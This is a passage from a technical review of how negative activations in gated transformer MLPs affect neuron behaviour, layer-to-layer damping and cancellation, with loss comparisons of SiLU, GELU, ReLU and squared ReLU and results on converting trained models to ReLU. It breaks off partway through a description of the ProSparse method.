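The effect on the residual stream depends on how w_out compares with w_in. Suppose a neuron's w_in and w_out are the same vector of length 1, and x has a component of 2 along it, so that u = 2. With g = +1, the neuron adds 1.46 to that component. With g = −1, it subtracts 0.54. If the component is −2 instead, the neuron with g = −1 adds 0.54, which also moves the component towards zero. This neuron therefore amplifies the component when its gate is open and weakly shrinks it when its gate is closed, whatever the component's sign. If w_out points the opposite way to w_in, the neuron shrinks the component when its gate is open and weakly amplifies it when its gate is closed.

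*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examined how common such neurons are by computing the cosines between the three weight vectors of each neuron in 12 gated models. It sorted the neurons into six classes, counting a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, so only the size of the cosine between w_gate and w_out is informative.

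| Cosine of w_in and w_out | w_gate lies along w_out | w_gate does not lie along w_out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

In a conditional neuron, the gate responds to something other than what the neuron changes. Gerstner and Schütze describe a conditional enrichment neuron whose w_in and w_out both represent "review" as the next token, while w_gate represents the prediction of a verb. If the model predicts a verb, the neuron amplifies the evidence for or against "review". If the residual stream weakly indicates that no verb is coming, the gate's output is slightly negative, and the neuron reduces that evidence.

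In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons write along a direction that they also read, and about half do in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. This is also the most common type among such neurons in the early and middle layers of the other 11 models, while in the last layers w_in and w_out tend to oppose each other. Few neurons come close to the ideal types, and most of the cosines are well below 1, so a neuron usually adds something related to what it reads rather than an exact copy.

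Enrichment neurons, which amplify their input direction when their gates are open, have open gates least often. In data from OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between the cosine similarity of a neuron's w_in and w_out and the share of tokens on which its gate is open. Enrichment neurons therefore spend most of their time with their gates closed, when they weaken that direction instead.

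### A neuron that promotes "again"

Neuron 31.9634, in the last layer of OLMo-7B, shows what a neuron can do when its gate is closed. Its output weights point towards "again", so adding them to the residual stream makes the model more likely to predict that word. Its gate weights and linear input weights both point the opposite way, which makes it a depletion neuron.

Gerstner and Schütze measured the signs of g and u on 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text. On 67.7% of tokens, the gate was open and the linear branch was negative, even though w_gate and w_in are so similar that one would expect g and u to have the same sign on most tokens. The strongest activations with this combination of signs often came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". When the linear branch was positive, they found no obvious pattern, whether the gate was open or closed.

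The clearest pattern appeared when both factors were negative, which happened on 17.3% of tokens. The strongest activations came where "again" was the next word or a plausible one, such as after "once". The residual stream there already points towards "again", while the gate and linear input weights point away from it, so g and u are both negative and the output is positive. The neuron therefore adds more of the "again" direction, although its weights would lead us to expect it to remove that direction, and with a ReLU gate it would add nothing.

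With the gate closed, the neuron's largest output was 1.58, compared with extremes of 3.48 and −5.12 with the gate open. SiLU never falls below −0.278, so the linear branch must have been −5.7 or lower to produce 1.58. A researcher who looked only at the texts with the neuron's largest outputs, the usual way to study a neuron, would have missed the "again" cases.

This is only one neuron, and Gerstner and Schütze chose it because its output weights single out a few words unusually clearly. They didn't test how removing it changes the model's predictions. The example shows that a neuron can write a specific, readable signal while its gate is closed, but not that this is common. *Weakening Neurons* (2026), a later paper by Gerstner and colleagues, suggests that the effect is more general. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, the paper finds that neurons whose output weights oppose their input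 weights have a strong effect when their gate values are negative.

### From one neuron to a whole layer

Dam and Gopalakrishnan call a neuron strengthening if w_in · w_out is positive and weakening if it is negative, after weighting the product by the learned scales of the normalisation step. In the middle layers of their ten gated models, between 53% and 91% of neurons are strengthening. Many of these would fall short of the 0.5 cutoff in the six-way classification, but even a moderate cosine is much larger than chance would produce. Two random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, while the median neuron in Mistral 7B has one of 0.40.

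The damping of a direction is how much the MLP's output along that direction falls for each unit of the direction added to the input. For example, if adding a vector of length 1 to the residual stream lowers the MLP's output along that vector by 0.3, the damping is 0.3, and 0.7 of the added vector is left after the MLP.

The average damping over all directions follows from the formula for a single neuron. Leave normalisation aside for a moment, and let the input x move by a small step ε along a unit vector v. The linear branch changes by ε(w_in · v) and the gate's pre-activation by ε(w_gate · v), so the neuron's contribution changes by

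ε [SiLU(g)(w_in · v) + SiLU′(g) u (w_gate · v)] w_out

The part of this change that lies along v is the bracket times w_out · v. For a random unit vector v in d dimensions, the average of (a · v)(b · v) is a · b / d. Averaging over directions therefore replaces each pair of products with a single product of weights. Adding up the neurons and reversing the sign gives

average damping = −(1/d) Σ [SiLU(g)(w_in · w_out) + SiLU′(g) u (w_gate · w_out)]

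When a strengthening neuron's gate is closed, SiLU(g) is negative and w_in · w_out is positive, so the first term in the bracket is negative and the neuron adds to the damping. When the gate is open, the neuron amplifies what it reads, which reduces the damping. Weakening neurons have the opposite effect in each state. If ReLU replaced SiLU, closed neurons would contribute nothing to the sum.

Normalisation mainly multiplies the sum by √d/‖r‖, where r is the residual stream before normalisation. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's full formula includes this step. Its results differed from direct measurements of the damping by a median of 0.0002 over 376 layers in 16 models.

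In the middle layers of the ten gated models, the average damping was between 0.146 and 0.455, so an MLP in these layers writes against a random direction by 15% to 46% of its size. Closed strengthening neurons supplied at least 59% of this damping in every model. Each has a weak effect, but there are many of them. The open neurons largely offset one another, because the strengthening ones amplify and the weakening ones damp. Dropping every closed gate from the formula reduced the average damping to between −0.023 and +0.022 in seven of the models, to 0.032 in Gemma-2B, to 0.034 in Phi-3-mini and to 0.100 in OLMo-1B.

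Treating closed gates as off, as the ReLU approximation does, causes a serious error. In seven models, on average, the MLP removes between about a seventh and almost half of a vector that an earlier layer adds, but an analysis with this approximation would show almost no average effect.

Damping varies widely between directions, so a particular feature may grow even where the average direction shrinks. At a sample of tokens and layers, the MLP shrank 62% to 78% of the directions along which its response is a simple scaling, and amplified the rest. The most strongly damped 5% had a damping above 0.77, and in some models above 1.3, which more than cancels the original. Another 5% had a damping below −0.33, meaning the MLP increased them by at least a third.

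Dam and Gopalakrishnan cut each of their 16 documents to 192 tokens. The length seems to matter little, because the damping of the preceding layer's contribution was only 1% to 17% higher on texts of 2,048 tokens. Model size is a bigger limitation, since the largest of the ten models has 8 billion parameters. They also made a few measurements on gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through a few of many smaller MLPs), and found an average damping of just 0.063. Its gates and linear branches differ slightly from standard SwiGLU, so it's unclear whether size contributes to the lower damping.

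These figures describe roughly the second to fifth eighths of each model's layers. Weakening neurons are more common in the last layers, so the same reasoning suggests that closed gates there amplify slightly more often than they damp.

### Why neighbouring layers cancel

Damping offers an explanation for a pattern that other researchers had interpreted differently. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, called the layers' writes. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the writes of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. If two such writes are equally long, the second removes a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average, and GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show it even between adjacent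 layers.

The pattern develops during training: in OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of pretraining and visible after 21%. It comes mainly from the MLPs, whose outputs oppose those of both the attention layer and the MLP before them. It is strongest on numbers, dates and punctuation, and becomes slightly more frequent as the preceding text gets longer.

Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as "propose and reject", in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones, using additional context from its attention. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might delete two of them. They say that this framework fits their results but that they did not test it directly.

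Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested a simpler alternative, in which the next MLP shrinks whatever it reads and the previous layer's write is just part of its input. They ran each MLP twice, once normally and once with the previous layer's write subtracted from its input. This splits the next layer's output along that write into three parts:

next layer's output along the previous write = A + C − D

Here A is what the next layer's attention writes along the direction of the previous write, C is what its MLP would write along that direction without the previous write, and D is how much less the MLP writes there because the previous write is present. All three are fractions of the previous write's length. In Llama-3.2-1B, A is −0.022, C is 0.275 and D is 0.497, so the next layer removes about 24% of the previous write. Without the damping measured by D, it would increase that write by about 25%.

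The table gives the damping of a random direction, the damping of the previous write, and the part of the previous write's damping that comes from closed strengthening neurons. The last column gives the average cosine between the writes of adjacent layers, after removing a few outlier dimensions and each layer's average write.

| Model | Damping of a random direction | Damping of the previous write | Part from closed strengthening neurons | Share | Cosine of adjacent writes |
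|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.455 | 0.497 | 0.531 | 107% | −0.222 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.304 | 0.336 | 0.355 | 106% | −0.184 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.160 | 0.145 | 0.203 | 140% | −0.029 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.146 | 0.151 | 0.161 | 107% | −0.041 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.184 | 0.177 | 0.217 | 123% | −0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.255 | 0.276 | 0.290 | 105% | −0.127 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.253 | 93% | −0.145 |
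| Phi-3-mini | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.121 | 82% | −0.052 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.294 | 0.318 | 0.227 | 71% | −0.170 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.152 | 0.118 | 0.142 | 120% | +0.031 |

A share can exceed 100% because other neurons have the opposite effect. In TinyLlama, closed strengthening neurons damp the previous write by 0.203, and open weakening neurons damp it by a further 0.015. Open strengthening neurons amplify it by 0.069 and closed weakening neurons by 0.003, so the net damping is about 0.145.

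Damping alone doesn't determine whether two layers cancel. OLMoE damps the previous write by 0.118, but attention and the rest of the MLP's output add 0.195 in that write's direction, so adjacent layers reinforce each other. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also found weaker cancellation than Patrawala and colleagues did. When they ran the original code on Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine in the middle layers was about −0.13, and only the strongest pairs of layers reached −0.2.

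### Does the next layer single out what the previous one wrote?

If a layer selectively removes features that the previous layer wrote, it should damp that layer's write more than it damps other vectors. Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared the damping of the previous layer's write with that of a random direction. In nine of the ten gated models, the write's damping was within 9% of the random-direction value, and in Phi-3-mini it was 20% higher.

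A random direction is a weak comparison, because real writes lie closer to the directions that neurons read. A second comparison therefore used the same layer's write at a different token of the same document. In all ten models, the next MLP damped this vector slightly more than the actual previous write, even though it never received the vector at the token in question and so had nothing there to remove.

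Patrawala and colleagues had two main pieces of evidence for selective correction. First, they scaled the previous layer's write up or down before the next layer received it. Doubling the write strengthened the opposition, and the relationship was close to linear, but a layer that shrinks everything it reads would respond the same way. Second, when they removed the write entirely, the next layer wrote along the missing vector, which they compare to a model repairing damage. In the decomposition above, this result is A and C without D.

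Their other evidence comes from a matrix that approximates how the layer responds to small changes in its input. Each eigenvalue of this matrix (in a symmetrised form) describes how the layer changes an addition along the corresponding eigenvector. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer removes the addition completely, and +0.5 means that it enlarges it by half. Patrawala and colleagues took the 50 eigenvectors that held the largest shares of the previous write and found that their eigenvalues clustered near −1 and +0.5. Uniform shrinking would give a single cluster, so they concluded that the layer removes some parts of the write and keeps others.

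Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same text and added two other vectors for comparison. The last column gives the layer's overall response along each vector. A value of −0.339 means the layer removes about a third of the vector.

| Vector | Eigenvalues below −0.75 | Eigenvalues above +0.25 | Overall response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous layer's write | 37% | 29% | −0.339 |
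| Same layer's write at another token | 41% | 16% | −0.350 |
| Random direction | 18% | 8% | −0.306 |

The strongly negative eigenvalues are at least as common for a write from another token, so they don't indicate that the layer is removing what the previous layer has just written. The positive ones are more common for the actual previous write, as they are in all 11 models on which Dam and Gopalakrishnan ran this version of the test. If the next layer selects any parts of the write, these figures suggest that it reinforces them rather than removes them. The figures are only suggestive, because 50 eigenvectors hold a small part of the write (a little over 15% in Patrawala and colleagues' data).

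If every MLP damps what it reads, each later layer should oppose a write, not only the next one. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that this happens. Two layers later, the MLP's damping was still 90% to 95% as strong. Mainly adjacent layers cancel because, by then, the layer in between had usually removed part of the write and attention was adding more along it, so the total was close to zero.

The evidence that closed gates cause the damping comes from interventions as well as correlations. The magnitude threshold from the section on near-zero activations, which mostly removes the outputs of closed gates, reduced the average damping by 11% to 26%. The matched control, which removes open gates at random, changed it by at most 2%, so general harm to the model doesn't explain the reduction. In two models, further training that gradually removed the negative outputs also removed the cancellation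 (see the section on converting trained models).

These results make cancellation between layers poor evidence of which features a model has rejected. They don't rule out selective rejection, because the tests compare whole vectors. In the "202" example, the next layer could delete "thousand" and keep "million" while shrinking the whole write by the usual amount. Detecting that would require splitting the writes into individual features, which neither group did.

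### Plain MLPs damp in a different way

In a plain MLP, a neuron contributes GELU(z) w_out, and a small step along v changes this by ε GELU′(z)(w_in · v) w_out. The average damping is therefore

average damping = −(1/d) Σ GELU′(z)(w_in · w_out)

where a gated MLP has the value of the activation function, a plain one has its slope. GELU's slope is negative only below −0.75 and never falls below −0.13, so a strengthening neuron can damp only in that range, and only weakly. A weakening neuron damps wherever the slope is positive, most of all when it is clearly on.

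GPT-2 and Pythia rely on these weakening neurons. The table splits their average damping by whether GELU's slope is negative or positive at the neuron's pre-activation. Negative damping values mean amplification.

| Model | Average damping | Weakening neurons, positive slope | Strengthening neurons, positive slope | All neurons with a negative slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.279 | 0.308 | −0.012 | −0.017 |
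| GPT-2 | 0.227 | 0.236 | −0.023 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.140 | 0.150 | −0.016 | 0.006 |

Where GELU's slope is negative, strengthening neurons damp and weakening neurons amplify, so their effects nearly cancel out. Dam and Gopalakrishnan call neurons with a positive slope active, but these include neurons with pre-activations between −0.75 and 0, where ReLU would be off. Since most pre-activations in these models are negative, some of the damping from weakening neurons may come from just below zero. Pre-activations below −0.75 contribute little, but the figures don't separate negative pre-activations from positive ones.

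A gated model can also damp this way. When adjacent layers in OLMo-1B began to cancel, after about 33 to 64 billion tokens of training, the damping came almost entirely from open weakening neurons. They supplied 0.109 of the average damping, compared with 0.008 from closed strengthening neurons. Over the rest of training, the closed neurons' contribution rose to 0.165 and overtook that of the open ones. TinyLlama's neurons were already mostly strengthening at the earliest released checkpoint, and closed gates supplied most of its damping from then on. Damping can arise with or without negative outputs, so its presence doesn't show that a model relies on them.

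GPT-2 is also one of Patrawala and colleagues' exceptions. Its MLPs damp the previous write by 0.141, about as much as TinyLlama's, but the rest of its attention and MLP output adds 0.319 along that write, so adjacent layers reinforce each other. Pythia-160m damps the previous write by 0.361, and its adjacent layers cancel.

Since most of the damping in GPT-2 and Pythia seems to come from neurons that are on, a ReLU approximation might preserve much of it, although nobody has measured this. ReLU models can damp this way too, but they don't necessarily learn to. In OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, the average damping is only 0.026, and each layer tends to reinforce the one before it.

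## Training with ReLU from the start

To measure the effect of removing negative outputs, researchers train models from scratch that differ only in their activation function and compare the losses. The differences are usually around 0.01 nats, which is close to the variation between two runs of the same model. Most of these comparisons replace the whole activation curve, which also changes the positive outputs, and only a few isolate the effect of the negative ones.

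### Replacing the whole curve

Shazeer trained T5-Base models with different MLPs for 524,288 steps and measured their loss on held-out text. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* reports a similar comparison for gated models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens. The table gives the losses in nats.

| Models | MLP | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, Shazeer | Plain | 1.677 | 1.679 | 1.683 |
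| T5-Base, Shazeer | Gated | 1.645 | 1.633 | 1.636 |
| 1.5B, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* | Gated | 2.255 | – | 2.240 |

Shazeer also trained four copies of each T5 model for an eighth as long, and their losses had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.010. The differences between the plain MLPs are therefore no larger than noise. GELU's loss was 0.014 lower than ReLU's in the short runs, but that lead disappeared by the end of the long runs. Among the gated MLPs, GEGLU kept its lead over ReGLU, which was 0.011 in the short runs and 0.012 in the long ones. After fine-tuning, ReGLU had the highest average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and SwiGLU had the highest on SuperGLUE, its harder successor.

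Mirzadeh and colleagues repeated the comparison for plain MLPs at a larger scale. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT architecture on 100 billion tokens with ReLU, GELU, SiLU and the intermediate curve x σ(8x). All four models performed similarly, though GELU and SiLU were sometimes slightly ahead. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect that training slightly longer with ReLU would close the gap, which is consistent with the disappearance of GELU's early lead in T5.

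In the 1.5-billion-parameter gated models, SiLU's loss was 0.015 lower than ReLU's, although the paper describes the two as equivalent. SiLU's average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests was also higher, at 47.1% compared with 46.4% for ReLU. But accuracy is a poor measure of differences this small. Retraining the same ReLU model with a penalty on activation size raised its loss by 0.042 but lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

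Two other comparisons of gated models roughly agree. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) describes a gated layer with fewer weights. The ReLU version of this layer learned more slowly than the GELU and SiLU versions and ended up performing slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues found ReGLU comparable to SwiGLU in their 1.3-billion-parameter models. Smooth activations therefore probably have a small advantage over ReLU in gated models, of about 0.01 nats, that doesn't appear in plain MLPs.

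An advantage of that size can still matter to a company that trains models. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) estimates that lowering the loss by 1% is worth about 20% to 25% of the pretraining time for its models. But the advantage is tiny compared with the damage from removing negative outputs from a trained model, which raised the loss by several nats. The advantage may also come from the positive side of the curve.

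### Removing only the negative side

Dam and Gopalakrishnan kept SiLU for positive pre-activations and multiplied the gate's negative outputs, and the gradients that pass through them, by a factor λ. With λ = 1 the model is an ordinary SwiGLU model, and with λ = 0 the gate outputs exactly zero for negative pre-activations from the first training step. Their models have 51 million parameters, half of them in the embeddings, and were trained on 1 billion tokens of web text. Within each seed, all the models started from the same weights and were trained on the same data in the same order.

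The table gives both seeds, with the damping and the share of strengthening neurons in the middle layers.

| λ | Loss | Average damping | Strengthening neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.440, 3.438 | 0.015, 0.013 | 45%, 46% |
| 0.5 | 3.441, 3.440 | 0.027, 0.026 | 76%, 74% |
| 1 | 3.444, 3.437 | 0.044, 0.045 | 79%, 79% |
| 2 | 3.464, 3.455 | 0.063, 0.057 | 70%, 70% |

The average loss was 3.439 without negative outputs and 3.441 with them. Doubling the negative outputs made the loss about 0.02 worse. If negative outputs help at all at this scale, the benefit is too small to detect with two seeds.

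Dam and Gopalakrishnan estimate that their experiment can detect loss differences down to about 0.01 nats, which they note is about the size of the gap Shazeer found between ReGLU and SwiGLU. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the negative side accounts for SwiGLU's whole advantage. A larger pair of models, with 125 million parameters and 12 billion training tokens, reached a loss of 2.986 without negative outputs and 2.992 with them. This again shows no benefit from negative outputs, but the comparison used only one seed, and training repeated the same 1.5 billion tokens about eight times.

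The ReLU and SwiGLU models reach the same loss with different weights. The small ReLU models, whose gates can't output negative values, have 32% of the damping of their SwiGLU counterparts, and all of it comes from weakening neurons. About 45% of their neurons are strengthening, compared with 79% in the small SwiGLU models. In the larger pair, the shares are 23% for ReLU and 78% for SwiGLU. The difference in weights makes sense because closed strengthening neurons can't damp anything when their gates output zero.

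### Outputs and gradients

On its negative side, SiLU produces a small output and lets a gradient through, so training can still adjust the gate weights of a neuron whose gate is closed. A closed ReLU gate outputs zero and passes no gradient. Researchers often give the missing gradient as the reason for preferring smooth activation functions, because a ReLU neuron that is off for every input stops learning and may never recover.

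Dam and Gopalakrishnan tried to separate the effect of the negative outputs from the effect of their gradient. Keeping the negative outputs but blocking their gradient raised the loss to 3.484 and 3.493 in the two seeds. Keeping the gradient but setting the outputs to zero raised it to 3.764 and 3.809. Both versions did worse than the model with neither, so the harm probably comes from training a layer with gradients that don't match what it computes. The experiment doesn't show whether the outputs or the gradient matter more.

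Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) found clearer evidence that the gradient matters. In *Stochastic activations*, they chose at random between SiLU and ReLU for negative pre-activations during pretraining, then fine-tuned the model with ReLU alone. This model did much better than one trained with ReLU throughout. Both models end up using ReLU, so the difference can't come from what a ReLU network is able to compute. At least in this set-up, ReLU seems to do worse because it makes good weights harder to find during training.

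### Models without layer normalisation

In small transformers without layer normalisation, ReLU clearly beats GELU. Jha and Reagen (2024), in *ReLU's Revival*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia-70M architectures from scratch on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code, with and without layer normalisation. The perplexities in the table are low because code is easy to predict.

| Model | GELU, normalised | ReLU, normalised | GELU, not normalised | ReLU, not normalised |
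|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.688 | 2.757 | 3.197 | 2.936 |
| Pythia-70M, 128-token context | 3.512 | 3.590 | 4.086 | 3.736 |
| Pythia-70M, 256-token context | 3.054 | 3.107 | 3.570 | 3.273 |

In GPT-2 with normalisation, GELU's loss is about 0.025 nats lower than ReLU's. Without normalisation, ReLU's perplexity is 8.2% lower than GELU's, a difference of about 0.085 nats in loss. Removing normalisation raises the loss of both models, but it raises the GELU model's far more.

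Jha and Reagen trace GELU's problem to the attention heads in early layers, many of which spread their attention almost evenly across the tokens. By their measure, 58% of the heads in the unnormalised GELU model had nearly even attention, compared with 23% in the ReLU model.

The scale of the inputs may also be part of the explanation, because it affects how closely a GELU neuron resembles a ReLU neuron. Normalisation keeps the MLP's inputs at a steady scale, and without it their scale depends on the residual stream. If this is right, negative outputs are not the main cause of the reversal.

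Jha and Reagen also tested leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative pre-activations by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. They let the unnormalised GPT-2 learn this slope. When each layer had its own slope, the slopes first became positive in early layers and negative in deeper ones, but all of them ended near zero. Fixing the slope at values from 0.01 to 0.2 caused numerical failures, which came earlier in training with larger slopes.

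For negative inputs, an output of zero therefore suits these models better than a sloping line. But leaky ReLU's negative outputs grow without limit, while GELU's never go below −0.17, so a small dip might still have helped. The language models that people usually study have normalisation, and the ordinary ranking holds for them.

### Squared ReLU

Some recent models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 models, use squared ReLU, which returns x² for positive x and zero otherwise. Squared ReLU is the same as ReGLU with identical gate and linear weights, because ReLU(x) · x = ReLU(x)². Like ReLU neurons, squared ReLU neurons output exactly zero for negative pre-activations, but they are quadratic for positive ones, so a plain layer of them is not affine within a region.

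Three recent papers compare plain MLPs that use squared ReLU with SwiGLU MLPs of the same parameter count. Huang and Schlag (2024), in *Deriving Activation Functions Using Integration*, trained Llama-style models on 125 billion tokens. *ParGLU* (2026) covers a small mixture-of-experts model. Loshchilov and Ginsburg trained six sizes of normalised mixture-of-experts models that combine attention with Mamba-2 layers, an alternative to attention. The table gives validation losses, including only the smallest and largest of these six sizes.

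| Models | Total parameters | Squared ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Schlag | 1.1 billion | 2.337 | 2.353 |
| *ParGLU* | 75 million | 3.048 | 3.064 |
| Loshchilov and Ginsburg | 1 billion | 1.588 | 1.582 |
| Loshchilov and Ginsburg | 30 billion | 1.175 | 1.166 |

Squared ReLU has the lower loss in two of the papers, and SwiGLU does in the third, at all six model sizes. The losses never differ by more than 0.016 nats. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the activation function's negative side, because they also change the positive side and the gating. But they extend the main finding to much larger models. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, can have neurons that output exactly zero for every negative pre-activation and still have a loss within 0.01 nats of a SwiGLU model's.

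### Trainable negative branches

Huang and Schlag also present the best evidence that the negative side can be useful. They designed an activation function, xIELU, with two adjustable parameters in each layer:

xIELU(x) = a x² + 0.5x for positive x

xIELU(x) = b(eˣ − 1) − bx + 0.5x for negative x

Here a controls the positive side and b the negative side, and training sets both. At 1.1 billion parameters, xIELU reached a loss of 2.323, compared with 2.337 for squared ReLU and 2.353 for SwiGLU. At 3 billion, its loss was 0.015 lower than SwiGLU's, though their average scores on ten benchmarks were nearly identical.

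In shorter runs of 4 billion tokens, Huang and Schlag changed one part of the function at a time. Setting the negative side to zero raised perplexity from 17.52 to 18.40, an increase of about 0.049 nats in loss. That is several times larger than most differences in this section, and it shows that the negative side can make a difference.

The result is weaker evidence about GELU and SiLU than it might seem, because xIELU is a very different curve below zero. With b at its starting value of 0.8, the output dips to about −0.21 near x = −1, returns to zero near −2.4, and then rises without limit, reaching 0.71 at −5. A neuron with a very negative pre-activation is therefore active again. When Huang and Schlag replaced the trainable negative side with SiLU's, perplexity was 18.18, and the loss was only about 0.012 nats lower than with a negative side of zero. Squared ReLU, which has no negative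 outputs, did slightly better, at 18.12.

The short runs also don't reliably predict the results of longer training. SwiGLU did better than squared ReLU by 0.03 nats after 4 billion tokens but did worse after 125 billion, although other training settings differed too.

### What equal loss can show

The from-scratch comparisons are fairly good evidence that a transformer trained without negative outputs can do nearly as well as one trained with them. A model trained with GELU or SiLU may still use its negative outputs, though, because models that work differently inside can reach about the same loss.

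Gated layers can reach nearly the same loss and still behave differently. In Shazeer's experiments, a gated layer that multiplied two linear projections with no activation function had a loss of 1.648, compared with 1.645 for ReGLU. ReGLU's gates output exactly zero whenever their pre-activations are negative, while the other layer's gates pass negative values through unchanged.

The same problem arises on the positive side. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) replaces SiLU with a gate whose output doesn't keep growing for large positive pre-activations. In models with 9 million and 30 million parameters, the loss curves were almost the same as with SwiGLU. But zeroing open gates at random seriously damages ordinary SwiGLU models, so they clearly depend on their positive outputs.

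*Sparsing Law* (2024) compares ReLU and SiLU models of several sizes and finds that they perform comparably. But as the amount of training data grows, the share of active neurons falls in the ReLU models and rises in the SiLU models. With more training, a SiLU model may therefore become less like its ReLU counterpart internally, even if the two still predict text equally well.

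## Converting trained models to ReLU

GELU and SiLU models often score almost as well as before after relufication, which replaces their activation function with ReLU and then trains them further. A good final score doesn't establish that the original neurons were nearly ReLU neurons, because the swap may have lowered performance substantially before the further training restored it.

### Swapping, then retraining

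Mirzadeh and colleagues converted Falcon 7B, which has plain MLPs with GELU, and Llama 7B, which has gated MLPs with SiLU. They replaced the activation function in every MLP with ReLU and left the weights unchanged, which lowered accuracy. They then trained both models on 30 billion tokens of web text at a low, fixed learning rate, and the models quickly regained most of the lost accuracy. For Llama, 30 billion tokens is about 3% of the original training. *R-Sparse* (2025) describes this extra training as too expensive for many users.

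The table gives the share of exact zeros and the accuracy on nine tests, in percent, before the swap and after the extra training.

| | Falcon, GELU | Falcon, ReLU | Llama, SiLU | Llama, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact zeros | 1 | 94 | 0 | 62 |
| ARC Easy | 74.6 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 75.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 40.2 | 39.1 | 42.1 | 40.1 |
| HellaSwag | 57.7 | 55.4 | – | 55.2 |
| BoolQ | 73.5 | 70.6 | 74.8 | 73.4 |
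| PIQA | 79.4 | 78.4 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| LAMBADA | 74.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 71.5 |
| TriviaQA | 40.4 | 40.5 | 49.9 | 49.6 |
| WinoGrande | 67.2 | 67.5 | 69.8 | 67.1 |
| SciQ | 94.0 | 93.1 | 95.4 | 94.2 |
| Average | 66.8 | 65.2 | 68.4 | 67.1 |

(The original Llama's HellaSwag score is missing because the paper prints 69.9, which doesn't fit the printed average. The average implies about 56.3.)

Falcon's score fell most, by 5.3 points, on LAMBADA. This benchmark tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, so it comes closest to the models' training task. Llama's score fell most, by 2.7 points, on WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous references.

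Falcon lost 1.6 points on average after conversion, and Llama lost 1.3. Falcon should have lost less if resemblance to ReLU made conversion easier, because its GELU is closer to ReLU than Llama's SiLU is, and its plain MLPs have no linear branch to enlarge the difference. The two losses are too similar to rank the models, but they give no sign of such an effect.

The originals received no extra training, so the small losses could come from the new data as well as from ReLU. Mirzadeh and colleagues also fine-tuned both models with each of the three activation functions and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Falcon scored 27.9% with ReLU and 27.7% with its own GELU, but both scores are too close to the 25% expected from guessing for the comparison to be very informative. Llama scored between about 35% and 36% with all three. It adapted to GELU as well as it did to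 ReLU, so recovery may depend more on how easily models adapt to a new activation function than on ReLU in particular.

### Stable pre-activations and the shifted ReLU

The distribution of pre-activations hardly changed while Falcon and Llama adapted to ReLU. A converted model's sparsity is therefore predictable, since it roughly equals the share of pre-activations that were negative before the conversion.

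Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that this stability may mean the network still behaves as it did before. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) describes GELU models converted to ReLU with one epoch of fine-tuning. After conversion, 55% to 74% of the ReLU outputs were zero, and the models lost less than two points of accuracy. The share of negative pre-activations changed little, and the paper concludes that GELU's outputs there were already close to zero, so ReLU only made them exactly zero.

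The share of negative pre-activations can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't show how many of them lie in GELU's dip. What a layer does can also change a lot even when its pre-activations are stable. For example, a SiLU gate with a pre-activation of −1 outputs −0.27 before the conversion and 0 after it. If the pre-activations don't change, the gates haven't compensated for the new activation function, so any repair must come from the linear branch, the output weights or other layers.

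Llama's gates are open far more often than Falcon's neurons are on. To make the converted Llama sparser, Mirzadeh and colleagues tried a shifted ReLU,

ReLU(x − b)

which returns zero unless the pre-activation exceeds b. They chose b = 1 because about 95% of Llama's gate pre-activations lie below 1. After further training, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary ReLU, although it took longer to catch up.

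This result suggests that recovery doesn't prove the removed outputs were unimportant. In the converted Llama, about 38% of gates are open, but only about 5% have pre-activations above 1, so the shift zeroes roughly 87% of the open gates and lowers the rest by 1. If recovery did prove that removed outputs were unimportant, most of Llama's positive gate outputs would be unimportant too. Yet randomly zeroing only a few percent of open gates measurably harms trained SwiGLU models, as the section on near-zero activations described.

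### ProSparse and the effect of new data

Song, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ProSparse*, set out to make converted models much sparser than a plain swap does. Their method has three steps:

1. Replace the activation function with ReLU and continue training.
2. Add a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the absolute values of the intermediate activations, and raise λ gradually over several stages.
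3. Set gate outputs below a small threshold, usually 0.01, to zero.

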